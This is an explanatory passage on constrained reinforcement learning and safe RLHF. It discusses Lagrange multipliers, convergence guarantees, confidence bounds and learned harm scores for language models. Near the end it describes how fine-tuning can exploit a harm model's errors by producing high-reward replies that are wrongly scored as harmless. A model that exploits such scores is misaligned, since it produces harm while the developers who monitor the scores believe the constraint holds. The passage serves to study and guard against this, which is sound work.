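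Oscillation gets worse when each state has its own Lagrange multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a network that predicts these multipliers can become inaccurate as the policy learns to avoid a dangerous state. That state disappears from the training data, and the network may lower the state's multiplier although the danger remains. The paper proposes adding a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to a violation.

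In practice, caps on the multiplier are often set by trial and error instead of from the slack. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment. It sets the cap at the largest multiplier up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return at multiplier zero, which gave caps between 1 and 30. The average multiplier on the training tasks, over three seeds, peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap, so the cap does not seem to have been the main limit. But the rule is based only on lost reward, so it does not ensure that the cap exceeds λ*.

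### Language models and harm scores

Developers can fine-tune a language model with the same kind of constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises the standard form, Safe RLHF. One model learns a helpfulness score r from human preferences, and another learns a harm score c. Fine-tuning then maximises

E[r] − τ · KL(policy, original model), subject to E[c] ≤ b,

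where the average runs over prompts and replies. If one treats a whole reply as a single action, an episode has one step and there are no transitions to learn. What remains uncertain is whether training finds the best policy and whether the scores are right.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the training problem by adding optimistic steps to both primal-dual updates. Plain updates may converge only on average, but the paper proves that with these steps the final policy converges to an optimal one. An optimistic step extrapolates from the last change, typically by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, and is unrelated to low cost estimates. The proof assumes that the policy's distribution over replies can be adjusted freely, which a network's parameters can only approximate.

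In the two-action example, plain finite steps slowly enlarge small swings, and optimistic steps shrink them at the same rate. Optimistic steps take about 220,000 episodes to shrink the swings by two thirds at η = 0.01, and about 2,200 at η = 0.1. The KL penalty also damps the swings, and with τ = 0.1 and an original model that chooses both actions equally often, it achieves the same reduction in about 2,000 episodes at η = 0.01.

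*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed weight λ and penalizes only the excess over the limit, λ max(0, E[c] − b). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for this objective violates the constraint by at most 1/λ, since the penalty for a larger violation would exceed any possible gain in reward. A weight of 100 therefore limits the violation to 0.01, without any assumption about slack. The paper argues that a Lagrangian approach cannot give such a guarantee. This is true of a policy that is optimal for a single multiplier, which may be unsafe because safe and unsafe policies can tie, but the average policy of a primal-dual run can have a bound too. The paper's guarantee also applies only to the exact optimum, which training may not reach.

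*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, using a capped Lagrange multiplier and an existing 7-billion-parameter model that scores harm. It uses separate batches of prompts to check whether the estimated Lagrangian converges. Convergence would not show that the replies are harmless, because the same harm model supplies the scores for both training and the check.

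A high-probability guarantee is easier to obtain for a finished model than for a training run. HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues, replaces the constraint on average harm with one that must hold with high confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, if harm scores lie between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 fresh prompts falls below the expected score by more than about 0.015 with probability at most 0.01. This guarantee applies to any network, but the prompts must not have influenced its training or selection, and must resemble those it will receive in use.

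Such a test still checks the harm *score*, which can differ from the true cost. Suppose the learned model in the two-action example gives the risky action an average cost of 0.6 instead of 0.8. Training then settles at a probability of 0.75 for the risky action, where the average score is exactly 0.5. The true cost is 0.65, so violation grows by 0.15 per episode, or 1,500 over 10,000 episodes. λ looks stable throughout, and more data scored by the same harm model would still indicate that the constraint holds.

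Fine-tuning can make this error worse because it searches for replies with high reward and low harm scores. A harm model may misjudge only 1% of the replies in its test set, but if those replies are the most rewarding ones, the fine-tuned model may learn to produce them often. An agent that learns costs from experience corrects such a mistake because it observes the true cost on every visit, whereas a fixed harm model keeps its errors throughout fine-tuning.

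The threshold can be hard to interpret. If people only label which of two replies is more harmful, adding the same number to every score leaves all predicted comparisons unchanged, so the labels do not determine where zero lies. Averaging also lets harmless replies offset harmful ones. With a threshold of 0, 99 replies scored −1 and one scored 50 still meet the constraint.

Human ratings of the fine-tuned model's replies would test the harm model on the replies that matter. If people rate 1,000 of these replies between 0 and 1, the probability that the average rating is more than 0.048 below the expected rating is at most 0.01. Further training changes the replies, so the developer would then have to collect new ratings.
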